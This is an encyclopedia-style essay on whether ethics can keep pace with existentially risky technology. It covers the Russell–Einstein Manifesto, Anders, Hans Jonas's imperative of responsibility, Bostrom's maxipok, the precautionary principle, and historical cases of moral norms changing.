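# Humanist responses to existential technological risk: can ethical and social principles change fast enough?

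## The claim that ethics has fallen behind technology

Humanist responses to existential technological risk are attempts to hold technologies that could destroy humanity, or permanently ruin its future, to the standard of human dignity and judgment. Philosophers, scientists, religious leaders and lawmakers have made such attempts since 1945, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have recently joined them. Most start from the claim that people's inherited ethics cannot guide how they use their new powers, so they must revise it to survive. The atomic bomb prompted this claim, and later writers applied it to genetic engineering and AI. Critics object mainly that the revision comes too late, or that the resulting principles are too vague to guide anyone.

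### Existential risk, humanism and transhumanism

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave the usual definition of an existential risk: one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom does count the first atomic test, because some people feared at the time that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. He judges a risk by the best estimate available when people act, even if the feared event later turns out to have been physically impossible.

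Humanism is the view that institutions and technologies should be judged by human dignity, reason and welfare. The Amsterdam Declaration of 2022, reprinted by the magazine Humanist Perspectives in *Artificial Intelligence and Humanism in Action*, sets out a secular version. Its adherents hold that people must use human values to choose their goals and science to achieve them. They ground morality in the capacity of living things to suffer and flourish, and hold that it needs "no source outside of humanity". Religious humanists reject this last claim, and Christians among them commonly ground human dignity in the belief that God made people in his image. They can still agree with secular humanists that weapons and machines must be judged by whether they serve the good of human beings.

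Transhumanists want people to use technology to go beyond their present biological limits, and they disagree with humanists even about what counts as an existential risk. One of Bostrom's four classes of existential disaster is the "crunch", in which human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into "posthumanity", a society of beings with much greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives. By that standard, a world of contented, unenhanced people who had permanently closed off this path would be a catastrophe, though a humanist could call it a success. *Engineering Existential Risks* (Mitcham, 2021) quotes a similar view from Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, who thinks that a permanent freeze on technology would probably be an existential catastrophe. Both camps count extinction as a disaster, so they have little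 to dispute over nuclear weapons, but they disagree about technologies that would alter people.

### From Hiroshima to the Russell–Einstein Manifesto

The claim is almost as old as the atomic bomb. On 18 August 1945, nine days after the destruction of Nagasaki, the American editor Norman Cousins published an essay declaring modern man obsolete. Man, he wrote, "has exalted change in everything but himself" (quoted in the National WWII Museum's *From Hiroshima to Human Extinction*). Albert Einstein put the idea in its best-known form in a telegram of 24 May 1946, writing that the power of the atom had "changed everything save our modes of thinking" (quoted in Today in Science History, a collection of quotations). He was appealing for $200,000 to fund a campaign to persuade Americans that survival required a new type of thinking.

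The fullest early statement followed on 9 July 1955 with *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, signed by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Einstein and nine others, most of them eminent physicists. The signatories reported "on very good authority" that a hydrogen bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima was now possible, and that its fallout could spread death far beyond the target. "We have to learn to think in a new way," they wrote. They urged people to stop asking how their own side could win a war, since no steps could now lead to victory, and to ask how to prevent one. They thought a ban on H-bombs would help as a first step, but did not expect it to last once war broke out, because a side that built the bombs would defeat one that did not.

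The Russell-Einstein Manifesto (1955) argued that few people had grasped the danger of nuclear war because the word "mankind" feels "vague and abstract" and people scarcely imagine that they themselves and their grandchildren could die.

Günther Anders, a German-Jewish philosopher who had fled the Nazis and settled in Vienna, made this failure of imagination his main subject. *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956) compares a single murder with a mass killing. A murderer can still repent his crime, and others can mourn the victim, but nobody can mourn a million victims. Anders thought the size of such a crime makes it easier to commit, because it never triggers the inhibitions that normally hold people back. He concluded that people's capacity to act had outgrown their emotional, imaginative and moral capacities. In a book of the same year he called this mismatch the "Promethean gap". *Prometheanism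 & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) lists its four forms: between making and imagining, between doing and feeling, between knowledge and conscience, and between the manufactured device and the human body.

Anders set a harder task than Russell, who asked readers only to replace one question with a better one. Anders believed that the problem lay in the limits of the moral imagination, which he compared to the limited range of human hearing, and that the people in command of the weapons shared these limits. If he was right, a new principle would change little by itself, because people would agree with it without feeling its importance. He called for exercises to stretch the moral imagination, but whether they could work was "an open question" that only repeated attempts would settle.

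### The argument and who denies it

Set out in steps, the claim becomes an argument:

1. Technology now gives people power over the survival and the whole future of their species.
2. Inherited ethics grew up around acts whose effects were near and mostly reversible.
3. What people do depends at least in part on the ethics they hold.
4. Therefore people must revise their ethics, and must do so before anyone uses the power.

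The word "before" in the conclusion depends on Bostrom's point that societies learned to handle fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but can't learn that way from an error that causes human extinction.

Marxists object to the word "people" in premise 1. Dawsey, writing in the socialist journal *Against the Current*, argues that Anders traces the danger to the human constitution in general and leaves out capital, competition and class. On this view, particular owners and governments hold the power, so a moral appeal to humanity at large is misdirected. Anders had already argued that it would be absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. His argument is convincing about the victims but less so about who decides what to build.

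The Manifesto itself illustrates a difficulty with premise 2, because its closing appeal, "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest", invokes a very old value. The new element in 1955 was the factual belief that a great war would have no winner. The philosopher Peter French defends the premise in his foreword to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). He argues that utilitarians cannot work out which choice would bring the greatest happiness to the greatest number when a technology's effects, and the population it affects, are unknown. He thinks followers of Kant do no better, because they cannot tell whether approving the technology would mean using large numbers of people merely as means. French shows that old principles are hard to apply to new technologies, but not that new principles would be easier to apply,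 and he admits that he does not know what form they should take. Hans Jonas tried harder than any other philosopher to supply a new principle. He held that no one may ever gamble with the existence of humanity.

Those who put institutions and technical safeguards ahead of values dispute premise 3. Mitcham's example is the ozone layer. Chemical engineers invented the refrigerant Freon, and when its effect on the ozone layer was discovered, engineers produced a substitute. Governments then signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. His short account mentions no change in moral values. Bostrom adds an economic reason for doubt: markets may provide too little protection against existential risk, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. Even Anders lends support to this view. He described the bomb as the product of a vast organisation in which each specialist works conscientiously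 on one part and no one understands the whole. If conscientious people can together produce a monstrous result, making them more conscientious may not prevent it.

The New Republic took the opposite side in *Nuclear Energy Post-Hiroshima* (1945), which held that the only sure safeguard lay in "civilizing the human beings" rather than in controlling the weapon. History doesn't clearly support either side. Cousins went on to chair SANE, a citizens' group whose pressure, according to Arms Control Wonk (2017), helped produce the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, so in that case a moral campaign worked through an institution. Premise 3 also makes ethics only one influence on conduct among others, so the argument needs a further premise to show that treaties and engineering could not control the risk unless ethics changed.

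Others accept all three premises but dispute the conclusion. If ethics has fallen behind technology, people can either change their ethics faster or develop technology more slowly. Ord would like humanity to grow wiser, but if wisdom can grow only so fast, he recommends "pressing more lightly on the accelerator". Briggle and Mitcham, in *Cultural Lag*, warn more generally against assuming that the slower part of a culture is the part that must change.

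### Too slow

The claim that ethics has fallen behind technology draws on several ideas that writers often conflate. The oldest is cultural lag, a term the American sociologist William Ogburn used in 1922 for the delay between a material invention and the customs and laws that adjust to it. His main example was industrial accidents in the United States. He estimated that machines had made accidents common enough to justify workers' compensation laws between 1850 and 1870, yet a satisfactory set of state laws was in force only around 1915. The idea was available well before then, since Germany had such a scheme in the 1880s. Ogburn suspected that the laws would have come sooner if everyone had been a worker at risk of injury, because the whole society had to make a change that only one class needed.

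Critics found the concept of cultural lag subjective, as *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts, though it had a brief revival when atomic power arrived. The criticism has merit, because measuring a lag requires deciding when the law should have changed, and Ogburn conceded that this is often a matter of opinion.

The pacing problem is the tendency of law and ethics to change more slowly than the technology they govern. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that the gap is widening because technology is speeding up while legislatures stall and regulations become harder to change, leaving some problems under obsolete rules and others under none. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, raises the same concern about AI that acts through physical machines. Liu considers the lag a deeper risk than job losses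 because it determines whether public institutions can detect and limit other harms before they become entrenched.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, change "has become expensive, difficult and time consuming", as quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). One reason, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, is that people and firms by then have a stake in the technology and obstruct efforts to control it. *The Moral Check* (2026) treats this dilemma and the pacing problem as the same, but they call for different remedies. Passing laws faster would ease the pacing problem but would not help a parliament that does not yet know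 what to forbid.

Collingridge thought the dilemma manageable, and his answer offers an alternative to revising ethics in advance. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe his ways of keeping technology correctable, which include keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and choosing designs that tolerate error. Societies that did this could act without foresight and repair their mistakes. The advice suits power stations better than Bostrom's risks, where the first serious mistake may be impossible to repair, so someone has to judge the danger early, on poor evidence.

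One can check the claim that ethics has fallen behind technology by comparing four dates: when the technology was in use or in clear prospect, when someone stated a principle for it, when a rule became binding, and when an authority first enforced that rule. A binding rule is a law, treaty or enforceable condition whose breach can bring a penalty. Delay between the first two dates is a failure of ethics, while later delay is a failure of politics or administration. Less than two weeks after Hiroshima, Cousins announced that humanity must change, but the nuclear test ban took another eighteen years and still allowed its signatories to test underground. The date of first enforcement is hard to give, since the penalty for a breach would be whatever the other nuclear powers chose to do. Anders would add that a magazine essay does not show that anyone's ethics has changed, so the second date marks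 the earliest moment at which ethics could have begun to guide conduct.

### Too vague

A principle is too vague when two people who both accept it can act in opposite ways and each claim to be following it. The Manifesto's demand that people ask how to prevent a war is an example. One government may conclude that it should disarm, while another may build more bombs to deter an attack and say just as sincerely that it is preventing a war. Soon after Hiroshima, Time's *The Rooster* noted this habit in hundreds of statements that began with "The atomic bomb proves" and usually ended with whatever the speaker had believed before the bomb.

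The signatories of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto did not agree on what it meant. The physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie added a note that mankind should renounce war "as a means of settling differences between States", which does not rule out other kinds of war. The geneticist Hermann Muller specified that any reduction in arms must be balanced and cover all of them. Readers still disagree. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, reads the text as a call to go beyond arms control and renounce war altogether, while the National WWII Museum, in *Standing against "Universal Death"*, finds that it quickly slides into "a politics of moderation".

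The manifesto's vagueness was still useful. Russell and his colleagues promised to avoid any word that would appeal to one side of the Cold War more than the other, and a more specific text might have lost signatures. Arms Control Wonk's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* credits the document with giving momentum to the Pugwash movement, which brought eminent American and Soviet scientists together.

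When ethics falls behind technology, it can also become vague. The legal scholar Andrew Askland, introducing the volume by Marchant and colleagues, warns that ethics can decay into "empty platitudes" when its practitioners do not know the relevant facts. People who state a principle before they understand the technology have little choice but to state it broadly.

A simple test of a principle is whether a reader can tell from it who must do what, and what would count as a breach. "Remember your humanity" fails on every count. The resolution at the end of the Manifesto does better. It urges the governments of the world to acknowledge publicly that a world war cannot further their purposes, and anyone can check whether a given government has done so. It also urges them to find peaceful means of settling all their disputes, but it sets no deadline, so a government could put this off for decades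 without clearly breaching it. By contrast, a signatory to the 1963 treaty that exploded a bomb in the atmosphere would plainly have been in breach.

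## Hans Jonas's rule that humanity must never be put at stake

Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-Jewish philosopher and student of Martin Heidegger, left Germany in 1933, fought the Nazis in the British army and later taught in New York. He argued for a new ethics in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), a lecture to a congress of religious scholars in Los Angeles. His book on the subject, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, came out in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Theis (2019) writes in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung* that the German environmental movement treated Jonas's book as a reference work but read it selectively.

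### What older ethics took for granted

Early in the lecture Jonas quotes a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* in praise of human cleverness. In the chorus, people plough the earth and net fish, but the earth never tires and the sea never runs out. He thought moral philosophers had kept to this picture ever since. They treated dealings with nature as morally neutral, apart from medicine, because nothing people did could harm it for long. They assumed that human nature was fixed. They also judged acts by their near effects, so only people alive at the same time had a claim on one another. "Love thy neighbour" and Kant's rule against treating anyone merely as a means are both rules of this kind.

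An ethics concerned with near effects requires little expert knowledge. Kant held that a person of ordinary intelligence could know his duty without science, and nobody blamed a well-meaning person for unintended distant consequences.

Jonas argued that modern technology has overturned these assumptions. Industry can damage the whole biosphere, often irreversibly. The damage also accumulates, so each generation acts in conditions its predecessors never met and learns little from their experience. People can also alter human nature, and Jonas discussed treatments against ageing, control of behaviour through drugs or electrodes in the brain, and genetic redesign of later generations. When actions have such far-reaching effects, people have a duty to predict them, but they can never fully do so because their power to predict lags behind their power to act. Jonas concluded that ignorance of the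 final consequences is itself a reason for restraint.

Jonas drew the contrast with older ethics too sharply. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, points out that Kant called it a crime against human nature to prevent later generations from deciding matters for themselves. But Kant assumed there would be later generations, and Jonas's new question was whether anyone has a duty to ensure that.

### The imperative and the heuristics of fear

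Kant's best-known test of an action could not supply such a duty. The test is whether a person could, without contradicting himself, want everyone to act on the same principle. Jonas noticed that there is no contradiction in the idea of humanity ending, or of the living gaining happiness by making their descendants miserable. He therefore proposed a separate command, which he worded in four ways.

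Jonas presented four versions of one imperative. The positive version is to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life", and the negative version forbids effects "destructive of the future possibility of such life". A plainer version reads "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth", and the most general is to include "the future wholeness of Man" in what one wills. The versions differ in strictness. A government could break the plainer version by using up something later generations need, even if they survived without it, but it could claim to keep the general version merely by bearing the future in mind. Jonas addressed the imperative to public policy rather than private conduct, since only collective action has effects on this scale.

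To apply the imperative, the book adds a method that Jonas called the heuristics of fear, a heuristic being an aid to discovery. As Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, people first use scientific forecasts to imagine what a technology might do to later generations, and then deliberately let the prospect frighten them. Jonas thought that nuclear war frightens people without any training, but that slow ecological ruin does not, because its victims are strangers not yet born. Like Anders, he therefore wanted to educate the feelings.

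Fear of this kind is supposed to reveal what people value, because "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want." Jonas's example was Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose rulers breed and drug their subjects into contentment. Readers recoil from it and learn what they would hate to lose. A forecast doesn't have to be accurate, or even likely, to serve this purpose. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, stresses that fear can also give people an emotional motive to act responsibly.

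Jonas's next step, turning fear into a rule for making decisions, is more contentious. When forecasts conflict, he wanted decision-makers to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss, because the stakes are so high and predictions so poor. He based this rule on a ban on ever gambling with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". The words "as a whole" matter because Jonas conceded that an individual may sometimes be entitled to commit suicide, but denied that humanity could ever have that right.

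Jonas also answered people who mock a warning after the disaster fails to arrive. A warning is meant to prevent the disaster, so for those who gave it, having been wrong "may be their merit". That is fair to them, but it makes the rule hard to test, because a successful warning and a false alarm can look the same afterwards.

### Why there should be human beings at all

A ban this absolute needs a strong foundation, but people who do not yet exist have no rights on which to base it. Jonas accepted this and wrote that a duty towards them might be impossible to justify without religion. He tried to justify it through metaphysics instead.

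As Theis reconstructs the argument, a hammer has a purpose only because somebody made it or uses it, but a cat stalking a mouse pursues an end of its own, even without a plan in mind. Since humans and cats evolved from simpler things, Jonas inferred that something like purpose was at work in nature before there were minds. Where there are purposes, things can go well or badly, so nature contains values. He then claimed that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, and infinitely superior to having none at all. What is good in itself ought to exist, and if it is fragile, whoever has power over it ought to protect it.

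Jonas gives humanity a special place because only human beings can take responsibility for anything. If they died out, responsibility would disappear too. He therefore called the possibility of there being responsibility "of all objects of responsibility the first" (quoted by Franzini Tibaldeo). He answered those who doubted that a fact could impose a duty with the example of a newborn baby. The mere fact that it breathes, he thought, gives the people around it a duty to look after it.

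The step from fact to duty fails as a proof. Philosophers since David Hume have objected that no description of the world by itself implies what anyone ought to do. Jonas derives a duty only by adding a value judgement, that purpose is better than purposelessness. He came close to admitting this in an endnote, where he wrote that his axiom "exploits a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible alternatives. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, finds the reasoning normative throughout, and so at risk of being circular. The example of the newborn doesn't help, because it shows at most that people have duties to a child who exists, whereas Jonas needed a duty to ensure that there will be children.

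The Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* defends Jonas by arguing that the gap between fact and duty exists only for people who already regard nature as a valueless play of physical forces, a view Jonas had rejected. This defense is incomplete, since someone could believe that nature has purposes and still deny that these purposes bind anyone.

A more modest defence works better. Most people share the preference Jonas relied on, and would agree that a world without anyone able to care for it would be worse. They can accept a duty to preserve humanity without accepting his philosophy of nature. But this defence gives them only a very strong reason to preserve humanity, which other reasons could in principle outweigh, so it doesn't justify the "never" in Jonas's ban.

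### Two rival rules

The Chinese concept of *shengsheng*, roughly the flourishing of life, comes from the ancient *Book of Changes*. A modern reading of it leads to a rule close to Jonas's, that nobody should develop a technology able to destroy the species or civilisation. On this reading, people invented ploughs, fishing nets and houses to secure their future, so an invention that could end human life defeats the purpose of inventing. Applied to AI, the rule would rule out an all-powerful system capable of reflecting on itself. Enforcing it would take a worldwide political order, which does not exist.

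This rule is easier to apply than Jonas's, because it depends on what a technology could do and needs no account of the human essence. Its weakness is that it leaves out probability. Equipment for deflecting an asteroid from the Earth could also direct one towards it, so applied strictly, the rule would forbid a defence against extinction.

Bostrom's rule, maxipok, depends entirely on probability. In the 2002 paper that defined existential risk, he proposed that people should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He offered it as a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims. He rejected the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, because some chance of extinction remains whatever people do, so the worst case is the same for every option.

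The three rules often lead to the same conclusion. Mirror bacteria, for example, are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. If these bacteria could wipe out humanity and offered no comparable benefit, all three rules would count against making them. The rules lead to different conclusions when a dangerous technology would also protect people from another danger.

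### An example with two risks

Suppose a new technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction but would eliminate a separate 1 in 100 chance of extinction. Using it would raise humanity's chance of survival from 99% to 99.9%.

Under maxipok, people should clearly use the technology. The two options become roughly equal only if it removes as little as about a tenth of the separate danger. But if experts had underestimated the technology's own risk by more than a factor of ten, using it would be more dangerous than not using it, and an error of that size is quite possible with an untried technology.

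The shengsheng rule forbids the technology because the technology could destroy the species. But the rule is meant to protect survival, and in this case following it makes extinction ten times as likely. Someone who cared more about the concept of shengsheng than about the rule might make an exception, but they would then be comparing probabilities, as Bostrom does.

Jonas's wording leaves unclear whether his rule permits the technology. Using the technology plainly gambles with humanity's existence. Refusing it leaves humanity exposed to a larger risk, and the rule does not specify whether a government that fails to remove a danger is also gambling. A strict reader would probably forbid the technology, since Jonas wrote of the hazards of action. A reader who started from his command not to compromise the conditions for humanity's continuation could reach the opposite conclusion.

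Giving priority to the worse forecast doesn't settle the matter either, because there are two bad forecasts. Suppose pessimists put the technology's risk at 1 in 50 and the separate danger at 1 in 20. Someone who accepted only their estimate for the technology would compare 1 in 50 with 1 in 100 and refuse the technology. Someone who accepted both estimates would compare 1 in 50 with 1 in 20 and use it. Treating extinction as an "infinite loss", as the Center for Humans and Nature does in explaining Jonas, doesn't help. A 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an infinite loss both have an infinite expected loss, so a simple calculation can't rank them.

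In the chapter that contains the ban, Jonas discussed when a person may gamble with what belongs to others. He thought a statesman could risk everything to save his country from a supreme evil, but never merely to improve its condition. He objected that people usually take the great risks of technology to improve things. This distinction suggests he might have allowed the technology in the example, since its purpose is rescue, and it fits most people's intuitions. But his ban on gambling with humanity has no such exception, so his followers would have to add one.

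### The meaning of "genuine human life"

Jonas wanted to protect more than bare survival, but critics complain that he never defined what else he meant to protect. Theis lists phrases such as the "true" human being and the "idea" of man, and says that readers can only guess at the outlines of their meaning. He suspects that they rest on the biblical belief that God made man in his own image. The Transnational's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023) explains genuine human life as the autonomy, dignity, integrity and vulnerability of future people, but these terms are also broad. They can conflict too, since curing a disease reduces vulnerability.

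Jonas's reply, in a passage that Chernilo quotes, was that the priority was "to keep open the horizon of possibilities" that comes with the existence of the species, not to perpetuate a particular image of man. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* finds a similar thought in his criticism of Marxist utopias. Jonas denied that genuine human beings were still to come. He thought they have been here all along, with their greatness and their wretchedness, and that nobody needs to perfect them.

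The reply does answer the charge that Jonas wanted to fix one ideal of humanity forever, but a transhumanist could use it to argue that genetic enhancement opens more possibilities than it closes. Jonas would presumably answer that people recoil from such a future and should trust that feeling. But people don't all recoil from the same things, as his own lecture shows. He suspected that greatly extending human life would leave a world of the old with few young people and little sense of wonder, yet he admitted that escaping death was mankind's oldest wish.

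The ban is easier to apply to humanity's existence than to its essence. The meaning of extinction is clear, and a parliament could at least ask experts how likely a project is to cause it. No comparable test exists for damage to the human essence. Maxipok has a similar problem, since Jonas and Bostrom could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a world that had given up on posthumanity was an acceptable outcome.

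### Jonas's doubts about democracy

In 1972 Jonas already doubted that elected governments could follow his imperative, because they answer to present interests and "the unborn are powerless". In the book he went further and asked whether a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" might manage an ecological crisis better, and whether its rulers might have to deceive the public for its own good. Dinneen reports that the political theorist Kerry Whiteside, among others, has accused Jonas of eco-authoritarianism. Chernilo thinks Jonas sided with technocrats and was wrongly impressed by the central planning of the socialist states.

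Dinneen reads these passages as another use of the heuristics of fear, with Jonas describing tyranny so that people would accept restraint voluntarily and never need a tyrant. Some evidence supports this reading. Jonas hoped that "the grim truth can also inspire" the many as well as the few, and the Claremont Review of Books notes that he thought Marxist regimes had in practice been as devoted to technology and economic gain as their rivals. But he also wrote that the solution lay in austerity, "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", which sounds more like a plan than a warning.

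The better defence is that the imperative does not require tyranny. Someone can accept that humanity must continue and also hold that free debate is the best way to find out what threatens it. Jonas's own principles also give a reason to oppose dictatorship. If a genuinely human life includes the freedom to take responsibility, a ruler whom nobody can remove or correct puts the human essence at risk.

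Chernilo raises a further difficulty for any government. Some people alive today are too poor to lead a fully human life, and they may need the resources that Jonas would save for later generations. Jonas's imperative sets no limit on how much a government may ask of them, though voters could at least argue about what the limit should be.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the rule that lack of full proof of serious harm is no reason to delay protection against it. Dinneen writes that scholars generally accept that Jonas laid its theoretical foundation in 1979, although he never mentioned it by name. Bertrand disputes the connection, noting that Jonas never used the German legal term *Vorsorgeprinzip* and wrote only of *Vorsicht*, or caution.

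The dates support Bertrand's view of the principle's origin. West German officials were already using precaution in environmental policy in the early 1970s, and a federal law on air pollution and noise required it of industrial plants in 1974. Jonas's book came out five years later. His lecture in English came two years before the law, but few German officials are likely to have read it. Jonas may have had more influence on the principle's later spread. Governments around the North Sea adopted it in a 1987 declaration, the Rio Declaration on the environment followed in 1992, and the Maastricht Treaty made it part of European environmental law when it took effect in 1993. His book had been out for years by then, but its popularity in Germany doesn't show that it persuaded the diplomats.

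The two principles also differ in content. Bertrand explains that lawyers treat precaution as provisional, so governments can relax or tighten a measure as the science improves. Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away and that the mere possibility of the worst outcome was enough. Bertrand considers the legal principle too weak for the dangers it is meant to address.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle in its strong forms gives no guidance, because most decisions carry risks on every side. A ban on a pesticide may protect wildlife but let malaria spread, and a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. If a possible harm is enough to forbid something, the principle forbids both using the pesticide and banning it. Sunstein thought people miss this because they attend only to the risks that come readily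 to mind.

Defenders of Jonas can reply that his ban covers only risks to the existence or essence of humanity, and that few decisions carry such a risk on both sides. Sunstein also supported special precautions against catastrophe, provided that people counted the risks and costs of the precautions. Jonas could add that he meant to correct the bias Sunstein described by training people to fear remote dangers that don't readily come to mind. This reply works for most technologies, but it fails in the example with two risks, where both options could end in extinction. People would then have to give equal attention to the dangers of going without the technology.

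Sunstein objected much less to weak versions of the principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration, which applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage and asks only for cost-effective measures. In 1998 the European Court of Justice relied on similar reasoning when it upheld a ban on exports of British beef during the mad cow epidemic, although scientists were still unsure how dangerous the disease was to people. Precaution had gone from German policy to a ruling by Europe's highest court in less than thirty years. The governments that adopted it had agreed to weigh costs against dangers, which Jonas refused to do when humanity's survival was at stake.

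## How fast moral norms have changed in the past

Jonas wanted governments to adopt a new moral norm, or shared standard of right and wrong, before their technologies did irreversible harm. Whether they could do so in time depends partly on how fast such norms change, and past changes offer some comparisons. Historians can date the first organised demand for a new norm and the laws that followed it, and for recent decades pollsters can estimate how many people accept it. These measures sometimes differ, since a parliament may act before most people would have voted for the change, and people may profess a norm that they would drop under pressure.

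### British abolition

In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a society in London to end the British slave trade. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions to Parliament against the trade. The House of Commons voted that year to end it gradually, but the House of Lords let the proposal die, and war with revolutionary France then made reformers look disloyal. The Commons backed a ban by 283 to 16 in February 1807, and it became law in March. Between 1787 and 1807 British ships carried well over half a million Africans across the Atlantic.

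The navy sent two ships to the West African coast in 1808 to enforce the ban on the slave trade, but some traders risked the fines until Parliament made the trade a felony in 1811. The ban did not free people who were already enslaved. Freeing them took a second campaign, a great revolt in Jamaica and a reform of the Commons, and Parliament did not pass the Slavery Abolition Act until 1833. Most of the roughly 800,000 people it covered had to go on working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. Parliament paid the owners £20 million in compensation but gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

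Britain banned the slave trade 20 years after the organised campaign against it began in 1787. The emancipation law came after 46 years and actual freedom after 51. But a group of Quakers and Mennonites in Germantown, Pennsylvania, had condemned slavery in writing in 1688, 119 years before the ban. The 20 years measure how fast an organised campaign can win a law, while the 119 years also include the time it took for a small sect's view to spread widely enough to support a campaign.

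It isn't clear which figure is the better guide to new technology. The abolitionists fought an established industry whose owners had fortunes and seats in Parliament, and a norm about a machine that nobody has yet built would face fewer such opponents. But the abolitionists could show the public a diagram of a slave ship and bring witnesses who had sailed on one, while campaigners against a future danger have only forecasts.

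### Same-sex marriage in the United States

American support for same-sex marriage has grown quickly. The General Social Survey, which NORC has run since 1972, first asked about it in 1988, when 11% of adults agreed that same-sex couples should have a right to marry. By 2014 the figure had risen by 45 percentage points, according to HeraldNet's *Most Americans support same-sex marriage*, and the survey's director called this "one of the most impressive changes we've measured". The average rise was about 1.7 points a year. Support in the same survey reached 68% in 2018.

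NORC released its 2024 wave in June 2025 but advises users to consider how its way of collecting the data may have affected the estimates. Gallup's yearly poll gives a clearer picture of the recent trend. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) shows support for same-sex marriage rising from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, again at about 1.7 points a year, then slipping to 65% in May 2026. Support among Democrats has stayed at 87% since 2022, while support among Republicans fell from 55% to 37% in about four years, or more than four points a year. Some of that fall may come from changes in who identifies as a Republican. Even so, support among Republicans appears to have fallen more than twice as fast as it had risen in the country as a whole.

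American law on same-sex marriage changed about as fast as public opinion. Two men in Minnesota applied for a marriage licence in 1970 and lost in court. Massachusetts held the country's first legal same-sex weddings in 2004, and the Supreme Court extended the right nationwide in 2015, when most Americans already supported it. The British Parliament, by contrast, did not abolish the slave trade until fifteen years after the petitions of 1792.

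### The norm against using nuclear weapons

In the 1950s, many American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, then the country's most senior military officer, predicted in 1956 that their use "would become accepted throughout the world". Tannenwald (2005) argues in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that he was wrong because a "nuclear taboo" developed. By this she means a widespread belief that no one should use these weapons first, not just the fact that no one has used them since 1945.

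Tannenwald thinks the simpler explanation, that leaders feared retaliation, is inadequate because of the order of events. The important precedents date from the first fifteen years after Hiroshima, while the stalemate between the superpowers became a factor only in the 1960s, when a tentative taboo already existed. A worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons all pressed for a ban on their use, but the American government resisted because it wanted to be free to rely on them. She doesn't dismiss the other causes altogether, and in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) she allowed that luck had played a part.

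On her account, a significant norm took shape in about fifteen years, against the wishes of the most powerful state in the world. The norm is also unusually clear. It condemns any use of nuclear weapons, so anyone can recognise a breach. Military thinkers had argued that a weapon is neither good nor bad in itself and should be judged by how an army uses it, which would have allowed small nuclear bombs on remote battlefields. The law is still less definite than the norm. In 1996 the World Court found the use of nuclear weapons generally unlawful but could not decide whether a state might use them when its survival was at stake.

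Polls seemed to confirm that the public had slowly changed too. In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, and by 2015 only 56% thought them justified. The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino suspected that such polls were misleading because they asked about a distant event rather than a choice between American and foreign lives. In July 2015 they gave a representative sample of Americans an invented news story (Stanford News, 2017). In the story, Iran attacks an American warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress declares war. The president can either send troops to march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 Americans, or bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war.

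Different groups read that the bombing killed 100,000 civilians with a nuclear weapon, two million with nuclear weapons, or 100,000 with conventional bombs. War on the Rocks notes that only in the version with two million dead did more respondents prefer the ground war to the bombing. Even then, Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports, almost half preferred the strike, and 59% said they would approve if the president ordered it. About 59% would also have approved of the nuclear strike that killed 100,000, so a death toll twenty times as high made almost no difference to approval, much as Anders would have predicted.

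Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, conclude that most Americans have not developed a moral taboo against using nuclear weapons or killing civilians. Their earlier experiment with Daryl Press, *Atomic Aversion*, found only a weak public aversion to using nuclear weapons, which depended mainly on whether the weapons would be more useful than the alternatives.

These results mainly weaken the part of Tannenwald's case that rests on public opinion. She also draws on diplomatic statements, changes in military policy and the private scruples of the people who would give the order. A respondent approving an imaginary strike feels none of the pressure that a president would face from allies, generals and his own conscience. Still, the experiments make it hard to believe that voters would reliably hold a president back, so if the norm is strong, it is strong among a fairly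 small number of officials and diplomats.

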